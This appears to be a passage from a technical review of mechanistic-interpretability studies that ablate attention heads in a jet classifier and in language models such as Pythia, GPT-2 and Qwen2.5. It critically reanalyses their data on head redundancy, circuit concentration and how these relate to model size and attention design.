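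### Fifteen pairs in a jet classifier

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, ablated every pair of heads, but only within a circuit of six. Their model classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions, as coming from either a top quark or a lighter quark or gluon. Its inputs are the direction, momentum and energy of each particle. Four layers of four heads process the particles, and two more layers combine the results into a classification.

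The circuit consists of the six heads with the largest single effects. With the other ten masked, the model scores an AUROC of 0.953, or 97.3% of the intact model's 0.979. Guessing scores 0.5, so the six heads keep about 94% of the model's advantage over guessing. Of 200 random sets of six heads, eight did at least as well as the circuit. One head of the circuit reached 0.868 alone.

Rai and Ganguly zero-ablated pairs of heads and measured the average logit difference in favour of "top quark" on jets that came from top quarks. In the table, L0H1 means head 1 of layer 0, with layers and heads numbered from zero. The effects of single heads follow from the sums that Rai and Ganguly report.

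| Pair | Single effects | Joint effect | Joint minus sum | Group excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1, L0H2 | 1.51, 0.73 | 0.73 | −1.51 | −0.78 |
| L1H0, L1H3 | 0.74, 1.50 | 0.74 | −1.50 | −0.76 |
| L1H1, L1H3 | 0.64, 1.50 | 0.64 | −1.50 | −0.86 |
| L1H0, L1H1 | 0.74, 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.74 | −0.10 |
| L0H1, L1H3 | 1.51, 1.50 | 2.57 | −0.44 | 1.06 |
| L0H1, L3H3 | 1.51, 0.54 | 1.73 | −0.33 | 0.21 |
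| L0H1, L1H1 | 1.51, 0.64 | 1.84 | −0.31 | 0.33 |
| L0H1, L1H0 | 1.51, 0.74 | 1.94 | −0.31 | 0.43 |
| L0H2, L1H0 | 0.73, 0.74 | 1.29 | −0.18 | 0.56 |
| L0H2, L1H1 | 0.73, 0.64 | 1.33 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| L0H2, L1H3 | 0.73, 1.50 | 2.25 | +0.02 | 0.75 |
| L1H0, L3H3 | 0.74, 0.54 | 1.15 | −0.13 | 0.41 |
| L0H2, L3H3 | 0.73, 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| L1H3, L3H3 | 1.50, 0.54 | 2.02 | −0.02 | 0.52 |
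| L1H1, L3H3 | 0.64, 0.54 | 1.18 | +0.00 | 0.55 |

Thirteen of the 15 pairs are subadditive, and the other two are almost exactly additive. Rai and Ganguly take this as a sign of redundancy, arguing that the remaining head partly compensates for the masked one. In an ablation experiment, though, compensation produces superadditivity, the pattern that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats as redundancy.

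### Four suspicious results

The four most subadditive pairs are the four whose heads share a layer. In each, removing both heads did less damage than removing the stronger one alone. Oddly, the joint effect in each pair also equals the weaker head's single effect to within 0.001. If this is real, removing the stronger head has no further effect once the weaker one is gone.

A mistake in the code is a far simpler explanation. Rai and Ganguly mask a head by setting a multiplier on its output to zero. If masking a second head in the same layer restored the first, only the second would stay masked. If the code also took the heads in order of importance, as Rai and Ganguly list them, the second would always be the less important one. This would produce exactly the numbers in the table, but confirming it would require checking the code. The 97.3% figure also relies on masking several heads in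 one layer, so it needs the same check.

The similarity of the heads' average outputs doesn't show that the heads are redundant. Rai and Ganguly averaged each head's output over 3,000 jets and compared the directions of these averages. L0H1 and L0H2 have a cosine similarity of 0.92 (1 means the same direction), and the three heads in layer 1, which they call relays, have similarities of 0.81 to 0.95. But averaging removes the part of a head's output that varies from jet to jet, which is the part that distinguishes one jet from another. Despite this similarity, L0H1 favours pairs of particles with a low combined mass, while L0H2 favours pairs with a high one.

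### Floor or serial chain

A floor can't explain the same-layer results either. The intact model's average logit difference on top-quark jets is about 3.7, and even the largest joint effect, 2.57, leaves more than 1. The same-layer effects are all below 0.75, and a logit difference can fall below zero anyway. Subadditivity also doesn't increase with damage in the other pairs. Removing L0H2 and L1H3 lowers the logit difference by 2.25, and their effects are additive, while removing L0H1 and L3H3 lowers it by only 1.73, which is 0.33 less than the sum of their separate effects.

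Heads in the same layer can't form a serial chain, because neither receives the other's output. The four pairs that combine L0H1 with a later head do fit a partial chain. Once L0H1 is gone, the damage from removing L1H3 falls from 1.50 to 1.06, and the damage from removing L3H3 falls from 0.54 to 0.21, which suggests that part of each later head's contribution depends on L0H1. Rai and Ganguly's path measurements are consistent with this. They put L0H1's normal output into a run on altered jets and measured how far the later heads' outputs moved. The change was 1.19 to 1.45, compared with at most 0.90 for any other head in the circuit.

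The match is incomplete. L0H2 also changes the later heads' outputs by 0.85 to 0.90, yet three of its four pairs with them are nearly additive. The path measurement records how much an output changes, whether or not the change affects the classification. Ablating L0H1 while holding one later head at its normal output would show how much of L0H1's effect on the classification passes through that head.

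## Induction heads in models of increasing size

The sorting models and the jet classifier are tiny, so they can't show whether redundancy grows with model size. Induction suits that question better because language models of very different sizes learn to repeat what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, and they can all be tested on the same kind of random text. Three papers from 2026 ablate induction heads in models with 51 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing two heads ends copying in one small model, while removing five has little effect on copying in some larger models. Much of this apparent trend depends on which heads the researchers removed and how they scored copying. Each paper has a single author and none seems to have been peer reviewed, so they may contain errors beyond those noted below.

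### Choosing the heads to remove

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested copying on 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. Each sequence contains one pair, A followed by B, and later a second A. The model is right if its top prediction after the second A is B. Accuracy is low even without ablation, probably because one repeated token among random ones is weak evidence that more repetition will follow.

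In Pythia 160M, zeroing L5H0 and L8H2, two heads that attend like induction heads, lowered accuracy by 99%, from 4.7% to 0.05%. In Pythia 410M, the damage depended on which heads Xu removed.

| Heads removed from Pythia 410M | Number | Accuracy | Correct out of 2,000 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.7% | 74 | – |
| Heads with the most varied output | 6 | 2.1% | 42 | 43% |
| L11H14 alone | 1 | about 1.9% | about 37 | 50% |
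| First set chosen by attention pattern | 3 | 0.85% | 17 | 77% |
| Induction selectivity of at least 100 | 8 | 0.10% | 2 | 97% |
| Induction selectivity of at least 50 | 11 | 0% | 0 | 100% |

Xu chose the first six heads by how much their output varies. The method collects a head's output on all the prompts into a matrix with singular values σ<sub>i</sub> and computes the participation ratio

PR = exp(−Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>), where p<sub>i</sub> = σ<sub>i</sub>² / Σ<sub>j</sub> σ<sub>j</sub>²

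PR is 1 if the output always lies along the same line, and it rises as the output spreads over more directions. Xu adds up PR − 1 over training, so heads rank higher the longer they respond to content. But a head can respond to content without being involved in induction. Most of the six attended to the current token or the one before it.

A direct search of all 384 heads found the eleven, only three of which were among the 30 heads with the most varied output. Induction selectivity is a head's attention to the correct position, which holds B, divided by a baseline for other positions. Xu's printed formula uses a fixed baseline that would limit the ratio to about 256, but some heads score in the millions on a similar measure, so the actual baseline must be the attention measured at other positions.

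L11H14 is one of the eleven heads, and removing it alone halves accuracy. The largest single-head effect is therefore at least 50%, and the whole group's effect is at most twice that of its best member. If the eleven heads had equal, additive effects, the group's effect would be 11 times that of any one head, so the circuit depends heavily on one head.

Removing the six heads together did less damage than removing L11H14 alone. More than half of the copying survived because most of the circuit was still in place. If Xu had stopped at these six heads, the circuit would have looked far more redundant, since a researcher could easily have attributed the surviving copying to backups.

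The ratio can also be too high if a researcher doesn't test every member of the group individually, because the denominator may then leave out the head with the largest effect. L11H14 attends most strongly to the first token of the text, and induction is only its second pattern, so a search that gives each head one label would not label it an induction head. If a researcher tested only the labelled heads individually, then removed all eleven together, and the best labelled head had an effect of 10%, the ratio would be 10 instead of 2.

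### The ratio in smaller models

Xu reports each head's individual effect for only one circuit. The circuit is in a 51-million-parameter model trained on simple stories mixed with passages that state a secret code word and later prompt the model to repeat it. The heads that retrieve the word attend to its first mention, much as induction heads do. In one training run, four of these heads are in the first layer.

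| Heads removed | Accuracy | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | – |
| L0H3 | 83.1% | 1.2 |
| L0H6 | 80.7% | 3.6 |
| L0H14 | 77.2% | 7.1 |
| L0H15 | 59.6% | 24.7 |
| All four | 15.1% | 69.2 |
| Four other first-layer heads | 84.7% | −0.4 |

The group-to-best ratio is 69.2/24.7, or 2.8, and the group excess is 44.5 points. The single effects sum to 36.6, so the joint-to-sum ratio is 1.9. The heads may compensate for one another, but since the score is accuracy, the intact model's margin between the correct answer and its competitors could also explain the excess.

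A 124-million-parameter model built like GPT-2 small allows a rougher estimate. Removing six heads lowered copying accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%. Three of the six are induction heads, each with a single effect of 5 to 10 points, and the other three have effects of at most 1 point. The ratio is therefore between about 1.5 and 3. Removing random heads from the same layers cost 5.5 points, so part of the damage isn't specific to induction. (Xu describes the chosen heads' effect as about four times that of the control, but 15.3 divided by 5.5 is 2.8.)

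These ratios don't grow with model size. They are 2.8 at 51 million parameters, 1.5 to 3 at 124 million and at most 2 at 410 million. But the tasks and intact scores differ, so there could still be a trend.

The number of heads involved doesn't follow model size any better. In Pythia 1B, removing three heads lowers accuracy by 94%, and removing six lowers it by 99%. Two heads account for a 95% fall in OLMo 1B. Four heads account for the whole score in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. In Pythia 410M, a 97% fall takes eight heads. Pythia 410M has 384 heads and Pythia 1B has 128, so the number of heads available may matter more than the number of parameters.

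The scores behind these percentages are unreliable. OLMo 1B's 95% fall is a drop from 20 correct answers to one. In Pythia 1B, removing 11 random heads from the same layers as the induction heads raised accuracy from 4% to 36% in one draw. Eight further draws averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28%. Xu tested three sets of heads that might have explained the rise, but none reproduced it. The intact model's 4% evidently understates how well it can copy, so it is a poor baseline for measuring damage. For Pythia 160M and 410M, Xu reports no random-group results.

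### One size, several training runs

Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model six times from different random starting points, and the heads with the most varied output differed from run to run. In the run shown above, removing all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered accuracy only from 84.3% to 82.6%. In a second run, removing four heads from those layers lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%. Removing the four first-layer heads that mattered in the first run lowered it to 25.1%.

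The second model therefore relies on two groups of heads and the first on only one, although they have the same design, training data and size. Xu didn't remove both groups together, so it isn't clear whether each can compensate for the loss of the other or each supplies something the other lacks. The larger models in all three papers were each trained only once, so there is no way to tell whether a difference between two sizes comes from size or from variation between training runs.

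### Removing the top five heads

The strongest evidence that larger models can do without their main induction heads comes from *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. Its prompts consist of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The score, called the induction gain, is

G = average loss on the first block − average loss on the second block

A model that copies well has a much lower loss on the second block. In each model, the experiment mean-ablated the five heads that attend most strongly to the token to be copied. It then ablated a larger "community" of heads connected to those five, first leaving intact any of the five that belong to the community, then ablating them too. The table gives the percentage of the induction gain that each ablation destroyed.

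| Model | Heads in model | Heads in community | Five heads | Rest of community | Whole community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 30 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 144 | 32 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 25 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 47 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 184 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 443 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 |

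Removing the five heads eliminates about 60% of the gain in each of the small models, but less than 5% in GPT-2 medium and large. Redundancy does not grow consistently with size, since Pythia 2.8B is larger than either and loses 41.3%, even though five heads are a smaller share of its total. Some difference between the GPT-2 and Pythia families seems to matter more than size.

The comparison is also uneven because five heads are 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but 0.7% of those in GPT-2 large. If a larger model has more induction heads, removing five leaves more of them intact, whether or not they compensate for the loss. Removing every head above a fixed selectivity, as Xu did, would be fairer. The experiment also gives no effects for the five heads individually, so the group-to-best ratio is unknown for all six models.

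The percentages understate how much the ablation harms the larger GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 medium, removing the five heads raises the loss on the second block from 0.20 to 0.62, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token, e<sup>−loss</sup>, falls from 82% to 54%. In GPT-2 large, it falls from 79% to 55%. These drops are large, but even halving the probability adds only 0.69 to the loss, which is under 6% of the gain of about 12.4. In GPT-2 small, the same ablation lowers the probability from 81% to about 0.05%. GPT-2 medium and large still copy without these heads, but much less confidently.

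### How the communities form

The communities come from the model's weights, without any information about what the heads do. Let W be the matrix through which one head writes to the residual stream, and R the matrix through which a head in a later layer reads from it. The coupling between them is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the first head writes mostly in directions to which the second is sensitive. A head reads the stream to form its queries, keys and values, so each pair of heads has three couplings.

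The procedure links two heads if a coupling between them is unusually high for pairs the same number of layers apart. A statistical correction limits the expected share of false links to 5%. The Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in networks, then divides the heads into communities that have more internal links than expected from their members' total links. The ablated community is the one where the induction heads are concentrated.

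In GPT-2 small, the division into communities is fairly stable. The algorithm placed all five induction heads in the same community in each of ten runs. It was run only once on each of the other models, and their communities can be very large. Removing the Pythia 2.8B community destroys 97.1% of the gain, but that community contains 43% of the model's heads, so the result does little to show where induction happens.

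### Where the overlap lies in GPT-2 small

For GPT-2 small, the paper divides the community further. Head 4.11 records the preceding token at each position, and its keys-based coupling to every induction head is the highest of any head's. Removing different parts of the community destroyed these shares of the gain:

| Heads removed | Number | Gain destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% |
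| The other heads outside the top five | 24 | 13.5% |
| Both of these together | 25 | 72.9% |
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

*The Communication Map* takes the whole community's effect as a sign of redundancy because it exceeds the sum of its parts. That sum is 76.2%, so the joint-to-sum ratio is 1.2. This small excess hides two very different interactions. Head 4.11 and the 24 other heads are strongly superadditive, with a ratio of 4.7 (72.9/15.4). The resulting group of 25 and the five induction heads are subadditive, with a ratio of 0.7.

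The first ratio suggests that head 4.11 has backups. Induction heads need a record of the preceding token, and some of the other 24 heads in the group probably supply one when 4.11 is missing. If all of these heads were removed, the induction heads would have little to match against. Tracing which of the 24 write more of that record after 4.11 is removed would test this. The group of 25 had a clearly larger effect than its controls, five random groups that each destroyed at most 3.5% of the gain.

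The second ratio would fit a serial chain in which the 25 heads supply what the induction heads need. But the two groups' separate effects add up to 133.7%, and the gain can't fall much below zero once copying has stopped, so their combined effect would be smaller than that sum even if the groups worked independently.

This also limits what the results for GPT-2 medium can show. Removing the 42 community heads outside the top five cuts its gain by 75.4%. These heads may include substitute induction heads, or they may supply records that the top five need. Copying largely survives when the top five are removed, which is better evidence that there are other copying heads.

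### When the control contains the circuit

Random groups are a weak check in the models with large communities. In GPT-2 small and medium, random groups matched to the community in size and layers destroyed less than 3% of the gain. In Pythia 2.8B, the community holds more than half of the heads in 17 of the 32 layers, so those layers have too few other heads to form a separate matched control group. The control group therefore included heads from the community itself, which made up 222 of its 443 heads, and it destroyed 90.5% of the gain.

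A second control removed 443 heads drawn at random from outside the community, without matching layers. This destroyed only 2.9% of induction, so removing that many heads doesn't by itself stop induction. But this control has too few heads in the layers where the community is concentrated, so it can't separate the effect of the heads from that of their layers. The five random draws also overlap heavily, because each takes 443 of the same 581 heads.

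A smaller test would avoid both problems. Judging from the figures, 221 community heads can be paired with 221 outside heads in the same layers. Removing each set separately would then compare two groups that match in size and layer and share no heads.

In GPT-2 large, the damage of 108.5% means the model did worse on the repeated block than on the first. Removing the 184 heads also raised the loss on the first block from 12.56 to 14.73 and the loss on ordinary text by 4.8, so the ablation harmed much besides copying. Random groups of the same size destroyed 20% to 24% of the gain. GPT-Neo is even harder to interpret, because random groups of 32 heads destroyed 63.5% of the gain without layer matching and 97.1% with it. *The Communication Map* treats GPT-Neo as a warning rather than as evidence, which seems right. The highest figure for the top five heads, 63.7%, also comes from GPT-Neo.

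### Redundancy during training

A large model and a small one may also differ in how much training they have had since a behaviour first appeared. In Michel and colleagues' small translation model, heads became easier to prune as training went on. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) reports something similar for copying in language models.

Dong's theory is that a behaviour appears when the last missing parts of its circuit form together by chance. Testing this requires counting the parts, so Dong ablated heads one at a time in four model sizes, at two checkpoints each, and counted those whose removal made copying fail. In the smallest model, soon after copying appeared, exactly two heads were necessary, one that attends to the preceding token and one induction head. Pythia 160M also had two. By the end of training, Pythia 410M and 1B had none, and accuracy stayed at 95% after the loss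 of any one head.

Dong then looked for the smallest group of heads whose removal destroys copying. This group grew from one or two heads in the "small/early" models to three in the "large/late" ones. If copying requires both a preceding-token head and an induction head, the smallest group consists of every copy of whichever type has fewer. A group of three would then mean that the model has at least three interchangeable copies of each type.

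This comparison changes model size and training length together, because Dong describes early results for the two smaller models and final results for the two larger ones. Isolating the effect of training requires comparing both checkpoints of the same model, while isolating the effect of size requires comparing different models at the same stage of training. The sweep covered all eight combinations of model and checkpoint, so the data to separate these effects presumably exist.

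A wider sweep of seven behaviours at three model sizes, up to 410 million parameters, doesn't settle this either. It covered steps 1,000 to 16,000 of training. In 32 cases with at least two necessary heads, removing one left a median of 17% of the behaviour. Dong takes this as evidence that circuits need all their parts. But the sweep counted a head as necessary only if removing it destroyed the behaviour, so it would have excluded behaviours with good backups.

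Training may also make single heads appear unnecessary by widening the right answer's margin, rather than by adding heads that do the same job. When the margin is wide, removing one head can shrink it without changing accuracy. Dong recognises this limit elsewhere and measures the margin instead of accuracy in six of the 32 cases, where accuracy had reached 100%. Measuring the margin for copying in the final models would show whether single heads really stop mattering.

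Two of Xu's results each follow one model through training, and neither shows redundancy growing. In the 51-million-parameter model at step 800, removing the four main heads left accuracy at 39.6%, while removing the whole first layer left it at 13.5%. At step 4,000, the figures were 15.1% and 12.9%. The other first-layer heads therefore made a large difference early on and almost none later, so retrieval became more concentrated in the four main heads. In the 124-million-parameter model, the same five heads had a selectivity of at least 50 before and after 8,000 further training steps on a different collection of web text. Both models are small, and the training runs were fairly short. The second result is also based only on attention patterns, so it could miss heads that come into use after an ablation.

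### Different tests on the same model

Xu and Dong both tested Pythia 410M, but removing L11H14 alone halved accuracy in Xu's test, while removing any single head left accuracy unchanged in Dong's. The group-to-best ratio is therefore at most 2 in Xu's test and too large to measure in Dong's. Task difficulty probably explains the difference, since L11H14 is one of the heads Dong could have removed. The intact model answered only 3.7% of Xu's prompts correctly, probably many of them by a margin so small that removing one head could eliminate it. It answered 95% of Dong's correctly, presumably most by a larger margin.

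The results for Pythia 160M conflict in a different way. *The Communication Map* removed five heads, including the two whose removal cut Xu's accuracy measure by 99%, yet 40% of the induction gain remained. That remaining gain hardly means that copying still worked. The average loss on the repeated block was 17.3, while guessing evenly among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8. The gain was still positive because the loss on the first block was even higher, at 24.2.

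Results from the three papers therefore can't be placed on one curve of redundancy against size. Venkatesh's induction counts for Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and the Qwen2.5 models are easier to compare, because they all come from the same test.

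## Pythia and Qwen2.5: model size or attention design?

Venkatesh argues that attention design, more than size, determines how many heads share a behaviour. One to six ablations destroy each of three behaviours in the Qwen2.5 models, while it can take more than a hundred in the Pythia models. But each ablation in Qwen2.5 seems to disable six or seven heads at once, and some of the damage probably isn't specific to the task. Size has no consistent effect in these results, and a more careful study of the Pythia models suggests that the larger ones compensate less for lost heads.

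### Three behaviours in six models

The Pythia models use standard multi-head attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. The Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh tested three models of each kind, ranging from 160 million to 7 billion parameters, on IOI, induction and factual recall. The induction test used 200 random sequences, each with one repeated pair of tokens. The factual recall test used up to 493 prompts with one-token answers, such as "The capital of France is".

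Larger models get more facts right, so Venkatesh ran the factual test twice on each model. The first run used all the facts that the model got right, and the second used only those that all three models in its family got right. The table gives the number of greedy ablations needed to remove 80% of the score.

| Model | Attention heads | IOI | Induction | Facts this model knows | Facts its whole family knows |
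|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

One entry is doubtful. For factual recall in Qwen2.5 0.5B, Venkatesh's table gives one ablation but the accompanying text gives eight.

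### Size within the Pythia family

The Pythia models can show the effect of size without the difference in attention design. On IOI there is no steady trend.

| Model | Intact logit difference | Best single effect | Best head's share | Group-to-best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.290 | 0.108 | 37% | at least 2.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.408 | 0.231 | 57% | at least 1.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.546 | 0.250 | 46% | at least 1.7 |

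The last column divides 80%, the least that ablating the whole group destroyed, by the best head's share, which gives a lower limit on the ratio. The smallest model has the highest limit and needs the most ablations. The best heads' shares are rough, because the single-head effects come from 20 sentences and the intact scores apparently from 500. They are also probably too high, especially in the model with 1,024 heads, because each is the largest of many noisy effects.

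More seriously, Venkatesh's intact scores are suspiciously low. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) also ran IOI on Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B and measured logit differences of 4.21 and 3.95. Those figures mean odds of about 67 and 52 to 1 in favour of the right name, compared with only 1.5 and 1.7 to 1 for Venkatesh's. Different sentence templates seem unlikely to explain such a large gap, so one of the experiments may contain an error, such as reading the logits at the wrong position. The higher figures are more believable because GPT-2 small scored 3.56 on Wang and colleagues' prompts.

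Whether a head counts as dominant depends on which margin is used. An effect of 0.231 logits is 57% of Venkatesh's margin for Pythia 1.4B but would be only about 5% of the margin that Gupta and colleagues found.

For induction, the count rises from 22 heads in Pythia 1.4B to 28 in Pythia 6.9B, but the share of all heads falls from 5.7% to 2.7%. The result for Pythia 160M can't be used to assess its circuit, because the intact model did worse than guessing on this test and so showed no copying that removing heads could reduce. Dong and *The Communication Map* did find copying in Pythia 160M, with different prompts. The group-to-best ratio isn't available for any of the six models, because Venkatesh scored individual heads by how strongly they attend to the token to be copied, not by the effect of removing them.

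The factual results depend heavily on the choice of facts. Pythia 6.9B needs four ablations on the 357 facts it answers correctly but 93 on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models answer correctly. With the first set of facts, larger models look steadily more concentrated (135, 36 and 4 ablations), while the second set shows no trend (135, 50 and 93).

The score probably explains much of this. The shared facts are easier, so the right answer leads by more, and more ablation is possible before accuracy falls. In Pythia 6.9B, the average lead was 1.098 logits on the shared facts and 0.647 on the larger set. Removing the best head alone lowered a score by 0.827 on the shared facts. If that figure is in logits, as seems likely, one head accounts for 75% of the lead, even though the model needed 93 ablations to lose 80% of its accuracy. A count based on accuracy can therefore make a behaviour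 look far more widely distributed than a measurement in logits would.

### One ablation, several heads

In grouped-query attention, each head still has its own queries, so the heads can attend to different positions. Researchers call these query heads, and call each shared set of keys and values a key-value head. If r query heads share each key-value head, query head i computes

softmax(Q<sub>i</sub>K<sub>g</sub>ᵀ/√d<sub>k</sub>)V<sub>g</sub>, where g is i/r rounded down

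Setting V<sub>g</sub> to zero makes the output of all r query heads zero, where r is 7 in Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B, and 6 in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

Venkatesh appears to have ablated heads in this way, since the paper describes the intervention as zeroing values and notes that ablating one key-value head removes a whole row of query heads. The rankings are also consistent with this, because in each Qwen2.5 model the five best heads for IOI have consecutive numbers and share one key-value head, as they would if every head in the group got the same score. A single ablation therefore removes a whole group of heads in Qwen2.5 but only one head in Pythia.

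Counting query heads changes the comparison between the two models closest in size:

| Behaviour | Pythia 1.4B, heads removed | Qwen2.5 1.5B, ablations | Qwen2.5 1.5B, query heads silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Induction | 22 | 6 | 12 to 36 |
| Facts the whole family knows | 50 | 1 | 6 |

The range for induction assumes that Venkatesh zeroed the values there too. If each of the six ablations removes a different key-value head, together they silence 36 query heads. They must involve at least two key-value heads, which silences at least 12 query heads. If all six had removed the same key-value head, the first would have done all the damage and the score would have failed at that point.

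By this count, only factual recall still clearly favours Qwen2.5. But six is an upper limit on the number of query heads IOI needs in Qwen2.5, since one of the six might produce all of the damage. Venkatesh's data can't distinguish one important head from six that contribute jointly or compensate for one another. Distinguishing these cases would require ablating the group's query heads separately, which is possible because each has its own output.

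*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* did ablate query heads separately, in six models that all use grouped-query attention. It ranked heads by estimated importance to a task and then removed the top one, two, three, four and five. For Llama-3.1-8B, the published scores give a rough group-to-best ratio:

| Task | Effect of top-ranked head, in points | Effect of top five, in points | Ratio |
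|---|---|---|---|
| Producing swear words on request | 81.8 | 85.4 | 1.0 |
| Grade-school maths | 28.1 | 48.4 | 1.7 |
| Rhyming | 18.6 | 34.5 | 1.9 |
| Writing code | 1.4 | 16.0 | 11 |

These ratios are upper limits, because another head in the group may have a larger effect than the one ranked first. That is quite likely for code, where two other search methods both ranked a different head first. Still, in the same model, with the same attention design, one head produces nearly all of the group's effect for swearing but clearly doesn't for maths or rhyming. Grouped-query attention therefore doesn't by itself concentrate every behaviour in one head.

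### Damage beyond the task

A head in layer 0 writes to the residual stream before any later layer reads it, so removing it can disrupt almost everything the model does. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, the most damaging ablation for both IOI and factual recall is in layer 0. In each model, the best heads for the two tasks share a key-value head. Venkatesh interprets these results as a concentrated circuit for each task, but if both tasks need the same component, the model could equally need it for most text.

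*Compressed Sensing* found such components and called them universal heads. In the Llama models and the two larger Qwen2.5 models it tested, removing one head from layer 0 or 1 lowered performance on several unrelated tasks. In Qwen2.5 7B, removing the universal head (head 3 of layer 0) lowered maths scores by 40.5 points and coding scores by 43.5.

If the two studies number heads in the same way, that head belongs to the group of seven that Venkatesh silenced in Qwen2.5 7B. *Compressed Sensing* also found two other members of the group, one in its search for maths heads and one in its search for rhyming heads. The group is evidently not a dedicated circuit for remembering names or facts.

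However, removing head 3 lowered the average on four general benchmarks by only 5.1 points. Silencing all seven heads could do much more damage, but neither study measured this. Removing some universal heads in other models has a more drastic effect. Without head 29 of layer 1, Llama-3.1-8B scores close to zero on maths and often repeats a single sentence of its reasoning. An IOI test would probably rank this head highly, even though the head isn't specific to IOI.

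The drops of more than 100% in two Qwen2.5 models may also reflect general damage to the models. After the ablation, Qwen2.5 1.5B strongly preferred the wrong name, with a logit difference of −1.030, whereas removing only the information that identifies the right name should have left it with no preference. The wrong name occurs twice in the sentence, so a model that could no longer follow the sentence might favour it simply because it is more frequent.

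That explanation fits Qwen2.5 0.5B less well, because its most damaging IOI ablation is in the last layer, where there is no later attention layer to disrupt. The 137.5% drop from this ablation more likely means that other components push the model toward the wrong name and that the ablated heads normally outweigh them.

Venkatesh found that ablating random heads in the middle layers did no damage to IOI, but this control is inconclusive because those heads aren't a fair match for a group in layer 0. The other key-value heads of layer 0 would be a closer match. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after each ablation would show how much of the damage is general.

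Venkatesh also reports a "phase transition" in factual recall between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Ablating attention in layer 0 lowers accuracy by 36.4% in Qwen2.5 0.5B, by 97.2% in 1.5B and by 92.8% in 7B. The paper is inconsistent about whether these figures come from one key-value head or from the whole layer. Either way, one jump across three models, each trained once, isn't enough to identify a threshold.

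### What a fair comparison needs

The two families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training method. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it. Training each design several times would be better still, because Xu's 51-million-parameter models relied on different sets of heads when only the random starting point changed.

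A test that takes less compute could use the existing models. In Qwen2.5, researchers would zero each query head's output separately and then silence all the heads that share a key-value head. In Pythia, they would remove single heads and then groups of six or seven from one layer. The single-head and group effects would then be comparable across the two families, so the group-to-best ratio would mean the same thing in both.

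Such a test should also use the same prompts for both families. For factual recall, Venkatesh had Pythia complete sentences and Qwen2.5 answer questions. Because of these differences, the published counts don't isolate the effect of grouped-query attention. A comparison that controls for the differences might still find that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits. Heads that share values can only copy information from the same set of vectors, which could affect how they divide a task.

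### Removing five heads from models of different sizes

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues tested whether circuit analysis works on large models by applying it to the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using multiple-choice questions. According to Venkatesh's summary, the standard techniques still worked at that size, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found were doing. This result doesn't show that large models have more backups, because understanding a component is a separate problem from redundancy.

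*Compressed Sensing* makes the opposite claim, that larger models depend more on a few heads. It measures this dependence by how many points a model lost when the five most important heads for a task were removed. But the larger models often scored higher before the removal, so they had more points to lose. On maths, for example, Llama-3.1-8B started from 78.5% and Llama-3.2-1B from 32.9%. The next table gives the loss as a share of the intact score.

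| Model | Maths | Code | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 69% | 21% | 79% |
| Llama 3B | 62% | 23% | 30% |
| Llama 8B | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50% | 91% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 93% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51% | 100% | 53% |

In the Llama models, the share lost falls with size for maths and rhyming and hardly changes for code. The Qwen2.5 models show no consistent trend for maths or rhyming, and all three lose nearly everything for code. So the table doesn't support the claim that larger models depend more on a few heads. It isn't good evidence for the opposite either, because five heads are about 1% of the heads in the smallest Llama model and 0.5% in the largest. Some of the results also vary widely with the random seed.

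The difference between the two families is larger than any effect of size within them. Five heads account for about a fifth of the coding score in every Llama model and more than nine-tenths in every Qwen2.5 model. All six models use grouped-query attention, so the difference must come from something else, such as the training data.

### Knowledge questions in three Llama models

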